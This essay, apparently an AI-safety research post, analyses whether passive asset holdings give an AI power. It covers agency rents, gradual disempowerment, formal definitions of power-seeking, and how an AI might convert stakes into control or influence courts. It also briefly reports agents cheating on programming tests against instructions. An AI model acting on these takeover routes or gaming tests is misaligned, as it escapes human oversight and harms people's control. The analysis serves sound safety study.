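The result in the example depends on the operator's 30 percent, a gain that economists call an agency rent. An agency rent is what an operator earns above the least it would accept, because the owner can't see everything the operator knows and does. Writers on AI disagree about whether these rents would grow as operators became more capable.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems become extremely good at reaching targets that are easy to measure, such as reported profits, while people gradually lose the ability to get what they really want. In his account, some systems also seek influence for its own sake and come to dominate. The economist Robin Hanson responded in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He took Christiano to mean that more capable AI systems would take so much that people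 ended up worse off than before, and he found no support for this in the large literature on agency problems. Models in that literature usually assume perfectly rational agents, and still tend to find modest losses. Hanson thought that rents, the extra gains agents can extract from their position, would probably grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work, so owners would gain too. He argued that it is far from obvious, for example, that a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers does worse by choosing cleverer ones.

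In the comments at Overcoming Bias, Christiano replied that the child is worse off if the king next door gets much cleverer advisers, because the rivalry between the kingdoms becomes too complicated for the child to follow and the child has to delegate more and more decisions to keep up. He added that in the standard models the owner is infinitely clever too, so they can't show what happens to an owner with limited intelligence. Hanson answered that a few models do pair a limited owner with a perfectly rational agent, and that these don't produce huge extra rents. He asked for a model in which two competitors both lose when their pool of advisers improves.

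When Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson later asked Christiano whether his scenario needed unusually high rents, he said ordinary rents would be enough to make AI systems rich. He expected people to become richer too, unless they came into conflict with AI, and compared this to the way a rising China makes Americans better off in absolute terms. But people would lose their share of influence over the future. The table above shows this pattern, with people's wealth growing 29-fold while their share falls to a quarter. Hanson had already granted that AI systems might save their earnings and eventually control most capital, but he considered that an old and separate worry. Much of the dispute was therefore about whether losing relative influence is a disaster for people who are getting richer.

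Carlier and Davidson also reviewed agency models in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, and concluded that the models can't show very much about AI. Despite a long search and conversations with specialists, they found only two papers in which the owner was less rational than the agent. A reader complained that the review didn't explain how they had searched, so they may have missed some. Still, two is few compared with the thousands of papers that Hanson had in mind.

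Most of the models also assume that the owner knows every action open to the agent. The economist Daniel Garrett gave Carlier and Davidson an example where the owner does not. An owner rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide, expecting it to capture the gas, but the agent knows of a chemical reaction that would work as well and would indirectly kill everyone. A model of this case would end in disaster, but only because the modeller assumed that the owner did not know about the reaction. Economists rarely bother to write such models, so their absence is no evidence that the danger is small. The standard models also assume that a court enforces the contract. Outside shareholders in Russia in the 1990s could not rely on that, even with human operators.

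The literature is clearer about what makes rents rise or fall. Operators can keep more when their tasks are complex and hard to monitor, and less when the owner can choose among several similar operators. AI could raise rents in some ways and lower them in others. Copying AI operators should increase competition, although AI sellers in Anthropic's experiments matched one another's prices without being told to. Monitoring may become harder. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, summarises an argument that the cost of automating work is falling exponentially, while people can check the results only as fast as human biology allows. Owners could have other AI systems check the work, but would then have to decide how far to trust those systems. Nobody has a good estimate of the share AI operators would keep, and it would probably differ a lot between industries.

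### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose influence even if their AI operators were honest and no AI system plotted against anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human work. About 60 percent of American GDP goes to labour. If AI replaced that labour, companies and governments would need people much less, and those that kept people involved anyway would be at a competitive disadvantage.

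Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, and can often ignore what those citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar where most taxes come from AI profits. AI could also replace the soldiers and police who might refuse an order. If people asked the government to share out the income from AI, they would come to depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes or their service as soldiers and police.

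Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but matter less, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford necessities. Relative disempowerment can become absolute when something people need is in fixed supply. In the example above, total capital grows 117-fold in 50 years and people's capital grows 29-fold. If the price of land rose in line with total capital, people's wealth would buy about a quarter as much land as it did at the start. They could still buy far more films, medicines and other things that AI made cheap.

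Income alone therefore gives limited protection. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank proposals for sharing the wealth by how much control they give citizens over the capital itself. A basic income gives citizens money but only an indirect say, through elections. A state investment fund adds the state's rights as a shareholder, and citizens who own shares themselves can vote them directly. Under the proposal that gives citizens the most control, each would own particular machines and have a switch to turn them off. That would restore something like the power to strike, which workers lose once nobody needs their work. Trammell and Ho don't think weaker arrangements must collapse, since rich countries still support many elderly and disabled people whose labour they don't need.

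The main objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that AI systems might stay loyal to the people they work for. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commenter, Ryan, argued that the problem would largely go away if everyone had an AI representative that faithfully looked after their interests and assets. One of the paper's authors replied that even perfectly loyal representatives might fail to solve collective action problems, but said he or she was unsure. Suppose every company gains an edge by removing human checks on its AI managers. Each shareholder's loyal adviser may then recommend removing them, even though all the shareholders would prefer that no company did.

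*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that power could become concentrated in a few business executives, officials and owners, but sees little reason to think they would lose it too. If their AI systems were loyal, the few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and companies could presumably notice that competition was reducing their control and agree to limit that competition. The paper adds that letting well-aligned AI make decisions could even increase people's effective control, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

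This is a strong answer for the people at the top, but for an ordinary shareholder it matters a great deal which AI systems are loyal, and to whom. A loyal operator would solve the problem. A loyal adviser could only warn about a disloyal operator, and the warning would not give a small shareholder, or Norway's fund, any more votes.

A capable operator could also change what the owner wants. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* compares people dealing with far more capable AI systems to a five-year-old whose parents can usually change what the child wants just by explaining consequences or offering something new. An owner in this position might approve every proposal and sincerely believe the company was carrying out the owner's wishes.

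### When the owner is the abler one

An AI owner's share would shrink in the same way. If it left its factories to human managers who kept 30 percent of the income and reinvested it, it would own 25 percent of the total after 50 years, just as people do in the example. Human managers could build up their share more easily than AI operators could, because the law already lets them own what they earn. An AI that only wanted to buy more computers each year might not mind, but one that expected a conflict with people would have reason to worry, since its passive holdings would be increasing its possible opponents' wealth faster than its own.

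A more capable owner would avoid some of the trouble that people would have. It could understand the operators' accounts, notice an overpriced contract and think of most of the actions open to them, and the operators would find it hard to change its goals. This should reduce the share that operators could keep. But even a very intelligent owner would still have to do some monitoring, because it can't tell whether a manager has hidden a cracked shaft without sending somebody to look.

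An AI that owned companies run by people would have a weaker legal position than people who owned companies run by AI, because courts and registries would recognise the people in each case and not the AI. The AI owner would avoid this problem if subordinate AI systems ran the companies instead. If those systems truly shared its goals, the owner would not really lose even the 30 percent they kept.

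## What the cases share and what such holdings add to an AI's power

Every owner in the earlier cases let somebody else run an asset and kept some part of the title, the income or the control. The owners differed in what they could do to an operator who disobeyed (their sanction) and in what the operator could use against them (its lever).

| Owner and asset | What the owner kept | Sanction | Operator's lever | Loss | Recovery |
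|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's fund, most companies | Title, income, a small vote | Selling, voting | Knows the business better | Modest, hard to measure | Can sell at any time |
| Norway's fund, Russian companies | Title | None that works | None needed, as states blocked sales and dividends | Nearly all of $3 billion | None so far |
| Apple, sapphire plant | The building, a claim on a loan | Withholding money, demanding repayment | Bankruptcy | Up to $439 million, and the sapphire | The building, part of the furnace sales |
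| Berkshire, its subsidiaries | Title, income, the right to step in | Dismissal | Knows the business better | Weak margins at BNSF, about $2.9 billion of wildfire settlements | Can replace managers, but not the money |
| Outsiders in Yukos's producers, 1999 | Title | Votes, until a judge barred them | Prices, new shares, a helpful court | Most of the income | A settlement for the largest holder |
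| Yahoo and SoftBank, Alipay | Income, until the contracts ended | Half of Alibaba's board seats, Ma's need for new investors | Title and the licence | Title and control | A share of profits by settlement |
| Arm and Hopu, Arm China | Title and a majority of votes | Dismissal, cutting off designs | The company seal and the register | Control for almost two years | A new chief, but only partial control |
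| Wingtech, Nexperia | Title | Lawsuits in China | A Dutch court's support | Control since October 2025 | None so far |
| Anthropic, its office shop | Everything | Changing or switching off the agents | None, apart from mistakes | Refunds and store credits | Immediate |
| Member of a Delaware AIC (proposed) | Income and the final say | Replacing the agent, dissolving the company | Runs the business daily | Untested | Untested |

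A firm of AI copies and an economy run by AI have no rows because neither exists yet.

The size of the stake explains very little about how the owners fared. Norway collects dividends from thousands of companies with an average stake of 1.5 percent, while Wingtech owns all of Nexperia and cannot run it. The owners who did well could usually count on a court, a registrar or many other investors to side with them, and the operators knew this. Anthropic needed no such help, because it controlled the computers that ran the shop's agents.

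### Why operators pay at all

An operator who could keep all the profits needs a reason to pay outside owners anything. In *Outside Equity*, Myers (2000) argues that operators pay because the owners can take the assets back. In his model, outside shareholders have an enforceable right to a company's assets but cannot stop the people who run it from keeping the cash it earns. These insiders pay a dividend just large enough to persuade the shareholders to leave the assets with them for one more period.

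Lambrecht and Myers (2007), in *A Theory of Takeovers and Disinvestment*, restate the condition as a formula. Let *K* be the capital in the company, *r* the return that the owners could earn elsewhere, and α the fraction of *K* that they would have left after organising themselves and taking it back. In each period, the operators must pay at least

*r*α*K*.

Owners who act now get α*K* and can invest it elsewhere at the rate *r*. Owners who wait get the dividend and can still take α*K* next time. Waiting is at least as good only if the dividend covers the return they give up, *r*α*K*. If the capital is 100, the return is 5 percent and α is 0.7, the operators have to pay 3.5 a year. A dividend of 3.5 forever is worth 70 at that rate, so outsiders would put up at most 70 of the 100, and the insiders would have to invest the rest.

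This condition doesn't depend on the company's profit. If the company earned 20 a year and the owners could only close it and recover the capital, the operators could pay them 3.5 and keep 16.5. Lambrecht and Myers also consider owners who could run the company well after taking it back. While business is good, the operators then have to pay the fraction α of the profit, which is 14 in this example. An owner who could manage the company can therefore collect more from its operators without doing so. This favours a capable AI over an ordinary shareholder, as long as the AI could really take the company back.

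Passive owners also lose when a business declines, because operators close it too late. In a numerical example by Lambrecht and Myers, the best time to close a company with capital of 100 is when its profit has fallen to about 2.9 a year. The operators keep it open until profit has fallen to about 1.9, while paying part of the dividend with their own money in the hope that demand will recover. Such operators would delay an AI that wanted to move its capital quickly from old industries to new ones.

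Berkshire's railroad, BNSF, easily meets the condition for payment. Berkshire is the only shareholder, so it doesn't have to organise other owners. American courts would enforce its decision to dismiss the managers, and other people know how to run a railroad. Its α must be close to 1. If BNSF's managers refused to pay dividends, they would probably soon lose their jobs.

For the outside shareholders of Yukos's producing companies, α was close to 0 in 1999. Once a judge had barred them from voting, they had no way to take anything back, so the operators didn't have to pay them anything. Neither a higher oil price nor a somewhat larger stake would have helped.

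The model explains Yukos's later behavior less well. Although Russian courts were not much better after 2000, Yukos began to pay large dividends for the sake of its reputation. The model gives no value to an operator's promise of future dividends, so reputation can have little effect in it. When α is low, then, operators could stop paying, but they may have other reasons to continue.

Acharya, Myers and Rajan argue in *The Internal Governance of Firms* that subordinates can also restrain a selfish chief executive, even where outside investors have little or no influence. This works best when the company's earnings depend on both the chief executive and the subordinates. An AI chief executive that could replace its subordinates with copies of itself would have less reason to worry about their reactions, so the company's outside owners would lose this protection.

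### A budget of attention

Some invented figures show how much an owner might gain by leaving its assets to others. Suppose that an owner has 1,000 units of attention a year. Managing an asset takes 10 units and monitoring its operator takes 0.1. Each asset yields 100 a year, of which an operator takes 5 percent if the owner monitors it and 30 percent if not. The owner could use its attention in these ways:

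| Assets managed | Assets monitored | Assets left alone | Owner's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 950,000 |
| 100 | 0 | 9,900 | 703,000 |
| 0 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 3,750,000 |

An owner that monitors its assets earns 95 times as much per unit of attention as one that manages them. Compared with leaving an asset alone, managing it brings in an extra 30 for 10 units of attention, or 3 per unit. Monitoring it brings in an extra 25 for a tenth of a unit, or 250 per unit. Attention doesn't limit how many assets an owner can hold, because even an ignored asset yields 70. On these figures, the reply's claim that owning can grow far beyond managing is correct.

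The monitoring cost isn't absurdly low. Norway's fund has about one employee for every eleven companies it owns, though it relies heavily on other investors to watch them. The gap between 5 and 30 percent also has some theoretical support. *R-Squared Around the World* models insiders who take part of a company's cash. How much they can take depends on what outsiders think the company is worth, so insiders can keep more of the profits that outsiders don't know about. In the earlier example of an economy run by AI, monitoring would also make an owner's share shrink more slowly, leaving the owner with about 80 percent after 50 years instead of 25 percent.

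With 10,000 assets, the owner is far wealthier but can still direct only 100 of them at once, as many as before. While directing those 100, it has to stop monitoring the rest, and its income falls from 950,000 to 703,000.

The income is also less secure than it looks. Suppose an operator can refuse to pay and keep the whole 100 for a year, and removing the operator takes 10 units of attention. A monitored operator normally keeps 5 a year, and at 5 percent interest a job that pays this forever is worth 100. If the owner is sure to remove an operator that refuses to pay, the operator gains 95 but loses a job worth 100, so a single operator does better to pay.

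But the owner can remove only 100 operators a year. If 200 refuse together, each has an even chance of keeping its job, so it gains 95 and loses only 50 on average. Refusing is profitable once more than 105 operators do it, about 1 percent of the total. If all 10,000 refuse, the owner can take back 100 assets and run them itself, for an income of 10,000, no more than if it had managed its assets from the start.

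Real owners seldom face this problem because courts and police remove operators for them. Operators expect this, so mass refusals are rare. The owner's attention matters much less as long as the state supports the owner's claims.

The danger comes from anything that affects many operators at once. In 2022 Norway lost the use of its shares in dozens of Russian companies at about the same time, though the companies had not coordinated. An AI that used copies of one model as operators would face a similar risk, since copies tend to make the same choice at the same moment. If it used human operators, a serious conflict between the AI and people would give every operator a reason to stop paying, and the courts would probably side with the operators.

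### Whether a claim that others honour is power

Passive holdings make an AI richer. An exact definition of power helps in judging whether they also make it more powerful, and writers on instrumental convergence have proposed several.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They picture an agent that moves between states of the world and receives a reward in each, with a different set of rewards for each goal it might have. The power of being in state *s* is

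POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now. *V*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, if each step counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ between 0 and 1. E is the average over all the goals the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the current state, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

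Suppose the reward in each state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that can never leave its present state has power 1/2, because that is the average reward. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there has power 2/3, because it can pick the better one. With *N* states to choose from, its power is *N*/(*N* + 1).

An AI with money can be put into this framework. Suppose, again with invented figures, that its money could buy any of eight outcomes, or that it could do nothing, which makes nine possibilities. If sellers and banks always honour its payments, its power is 0.9. If they never do, it can only do nothing, and its power is 0.5. If they honour a payment with probability *q*, its power is

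0.9*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*).

Under this definition, a claim that others honour therefore counts as power, and a claim they honour half the time adds half as much. A mine that an AI holds by force adds as much power as one registered in its name, if both let it reach the same outcomes equally reliably.

The average does not show which goals the AI's money can help it achieve, and this matters in a conflict. Suppose that people always honour the AI's payments for five of the eight outcomes, and always refuse the other three because these would harm them. The AI can still reach six possibilities, including doing nothing, so its power falls only from 0.90 to 0.86. But if it wanted one of the three outcomes that people refuse, its money would not help. People concerned about AI safety have most reason to care about these harmful goals.

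The formula also takes other people's behaviour as given. Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, adapts it to several agents by holding the others' behaviour fixed and measuring how well one agent could do, averaged over its possible goals. An agent has the most power when its teammates carry out every request and the least when they sabotage everything. In a chess game between two beginners, both players can have the power to win, because each could exploit the other's mistakes. That power shrinks if both improve. Stavrianos proves that when one player's gain is always another's loss, the players' total power is lowest when everybody is making the best reply to everybody else.

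A passive owner is in some ways like a player facing a beginner. It has a lot of power while its operators keep paying out of habit, and much less if they realize they could all stop. A commenter on the post noted that this version of the measure creates the new problem of finding out what the other players will actually do. The power of an AI with large holdings depends mostly on what its operators will do.

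Tarsney defines power without taking an average. He uses the word lottery for a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and writes *L*(*t*) for the set of lotteries that an agent could bring about in situation *t*. Situation *t* gives at least as much power as situation *u* if

*L*(*u*) ⊆ *L*(*t*),

which means that the agent could do everything in *t* that it could do in *u*. If it could also do something more, *t* gives strictly more power. A stricter version requires *L*(*u*) to lie in the interior of *L*(*t*), so that whatever the agent could do in *u*, it could shift the probabilities a little in any direction in *t*. Two looser versions allow the outcomes to swap places before the comparison, so that a free choice between two colours gives as much power as a free choice between two flavours. In symbols, *L*(*u*) becomes π(*L*(*u*)), where π is the swap.

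Tarsney proves that, under the stricter version without swaps, an agent that maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes is practically certain to choose more power. Under simple inclusion, an agent with unknown goals is only more likely than not to choose it. He suggests that money, energy and computing power may widen an agent's options in every direction, but warns that this requires much idealisation.

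He also gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that they would go along with any topping one of them suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, although none could force the others to do anything. By the same reasoning, an AI would have great power if people honoured all its claims, even if they could stop whenever they liked.

These relations cannot rank every pair of situations. For example, an owner who monitors 10,000 assets but cannot take them over can buy far more than one who manages 100. But the second owner can make its own steelworks produce something that no other steelworks would agree to sell, so neither owner's set of options contains the other's.

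Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of power could predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one to 25 percent, leaving the rest equally likely. An agent that cares only about avoiding one outcome prefers the first situation, because the second would leave an 8 percent chance of that outcome. An agent that cares only about getting one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 25 percent instead of 11 percent.

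An AI that mainly feared losing everything might therefore prefer to have a few power plants and data centres in its own possession, while one with a single very ambitious goal might prefer enormous passive wealth, even if it was precarious. We could not predict an AI's choice without knowing something about its goals.

Game theorists also define power more strictly, as what a player can bring about whatever the other players do. Passive stakes add almost nothing to an AI's power in this sense, because the AI can't use them without a bank, a broker or a court. A factory adds a little more if the AI can get fuel and run it with its own machines. This definition is the right one for judging what an AI could do if everyone else opposed it, but it is too strict for everyday purposes, since most people live comfortably with property that doesn't meet it either.

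### How far an AI would go

Even if passive holdings give an AI power, it may not want unlimited amounts of them. Thorstad complains that arguments about instrumental convergence often treat the claim that power would be useful for many goals as if it showed that many agents would pursue it. The arguments then need the much stronger claim that these agents would pursue power so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

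The reply about passive holdings helps with only part of this. If an AI can monitor 10,000 assets with the attention it would need to manage 100, it loses one reason to stop acquiring them. An AI that cared about people as well as money would still have other reasons to stop. Buying shares on a stock exchange is also very different from overthrowing a government, and making the first easier doesn't by itself make the second more attractive.

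They are connected in one way, however. In the budget above, an owner whose operators all refused to pay would lose 99 percent of its income. An AI with that much to lose would have a strong motive to keep courts and governments supporting its claims. It could do this by behaving well, as Salib and Goldstein hope, or by gaining influence over them, as Harari fears. Large passive holdings would strengthen the motive in both cases, and the AI's other values would strongly influence which course it took.

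Thorstad also doubts that counting possible goals can show what an AI would do. Turner and colleagues prove that, for most ways of assigning rewards, an agent does better to keep more states within reach, and being shut down leaves it with only one. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. The same theorem implies that most ways of assigning rewards would then favour entering Dreamland. If real AI systems behaved like this, people could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. If they didn't, because a sensible agent would see little difference between those states, the number of states in a model is a poor guide to what agents want.

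The same objection applies to the example with nine outcomes. Someone could divide "doing nothing" into fifty separate outcomes, and an AI with no money would then have a power of 50/51, or 0.98. The formula gives sensible results only if its user has already decided which differences between outcomes matter.

Thorstad's evidence that AI systems would have scruples is weaker. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused. But a model may not do what it says it would. Many of the agents in Vaid's experiments cheated on programming tests after he had told them not to, although cheating on a test is far less serious than disempowering humanity. Tarsney adds that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power is more than enough to worry about. Thorstad's argument shows that usefulness alone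 doesn't establish catastrophic ambition, but it doesn't show that such ambition is unlikely.

### Turning a stake into control

A defender of passive holdings could answer that the owner doesn't need control until it has a use for it. The owner can collect income from its shares now and sell them or buy control later. A passive stake would then work like an option, which is a right to buy or sell something later.

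This argument is good but limited. The owner of 10,000 assets could direct any 100 of them this year and a different 100 next year, while a manager with only 100 has no such choice. If the owner could take over assets instantly and at no cost, it could do everything the manager could and much more, so it would have more power by Tarsney's simplest definition. But real owners need time, money and other people's cooperation to take over their assets.

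Selling is usually the easier of the two. It requires a buyer, permission to sell, and a way to spend the proceeds. Norway can sell most of its shares within days but for years has lacked permission to sell its Russian ones. A very large owner would also drive down prices by selling, and few buyers could afford its holdings. After a sale, the owner has a bank deposit instead of shares, and a government can freeze the deposit just as easily.

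Buying control of a company with many small shareholders raises a different problem, which Grossman and Hart described in 1980. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $1 million each that would be worth $1.3 million each under a new owner. A small shareholder expects the bid to succeed or fail whatever he does, so he keeps his share unless the bidder offers the full $1.3 million. If everyone reasons like this, the bidder gains nothing on the shares it buys and still has to pay its lawyers and bankers.

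Lambrecht and Myers list several ways around this, including a toehold, which is a stake the bidder already owns. If the bidder bought 10 of the shares earlier at $1 million, it gains $3 million on them when the takeover succeeds. That covers $2 million of expenses, while a toehold of 5 shares would not. A passive stake can therefore make a later takeover profitable, and an AI with a tenth of every large company would start each bid with this advantage. An AI that wanted a company for its own purposes might also be willing to overpay.

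However, an AI can't buy control of a company at any price if somebody else holds a majority and won't sell. Buying control also attracts attention. An American investor that acquires more than 5 percent of a listed company generally has to disclose the stake and any intention to seek control. Governments can block purchases in sensitive industries, which would surely include the data centres, chip factories and power plants that an AI might want most.

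The contract with the operator may also delay the owner's control. In *Outside Equity Financing*, Myers compares a corporation, whose investors can eject the insiders at any time, with a partnership, whose investors commit their assets for a fixed period. Berkshire's first stake in Pilot was closer to the partnership, because the contract kept Berkshire from managing the company until 2023. A fixed period gives the operator some security, which may make it worthwhile, but an owner that needs the asset sooner has to wait.

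Owning all the shares doesn't guarantee that the operators will obey. Wingtech owns all of Nexperia but cannot run it, and says the Dutch court's latest order violates its rights as a shareholder (Nieuws.nl, 2026, *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan*). An owner in this position also risks being sued if it tries to build a replacement for what it has lost. Nexperia has sued Wingtech and three other defendants, accusing them of setting up a competing supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*).

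*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes a test for whether people who delegate decisions to AI are disempowered. Delegation alone doesn't disempower them, because they may still have effective rights to decide, ways to replace the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The same test applies to an AI that lets others manage its assets. It can take control only while it can still replace the operators, and for most assets that depends on institutions run by people.

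Even with those institutions on its side, an AI would have to know which assets to take over and then run them. Berkshire already had trouble deciding when to intervene in its businesses. The owner in the budget could take over only 100 assets at a time, and learning to run an unfamiliar business might take years, as it did for Apple after it bought most of Intel's modem business.

The option is also least reliable when the AI would want it most. Suppose taking control of an asset would be worth 50 to an AI in ordinary times and 1,000 in a conflict with people, and the chance of such a conflict is 5 percent. If people would let the AI take control 95 percent of the time in either case, the option is worth about 93 on average. If they would allow it only 5 percent of the time during a conflict, the option is worth about 48. Nearly all of that 48 comes from ordinary times, when the AI needs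 control much less.

An AI that foresaw this could take control early, while people still honoured its claims. It would then have to manage what it took or put subordinates it trusted in charge. Either way, it would take on the burdens that passive ownership was supposed to avoid. Taking control would also give people some warning. An AI that held 1 percent of every electricity company might be mistaken for a pension fund, but one that began buying majorities and replacing managers would be much harder to overlook.
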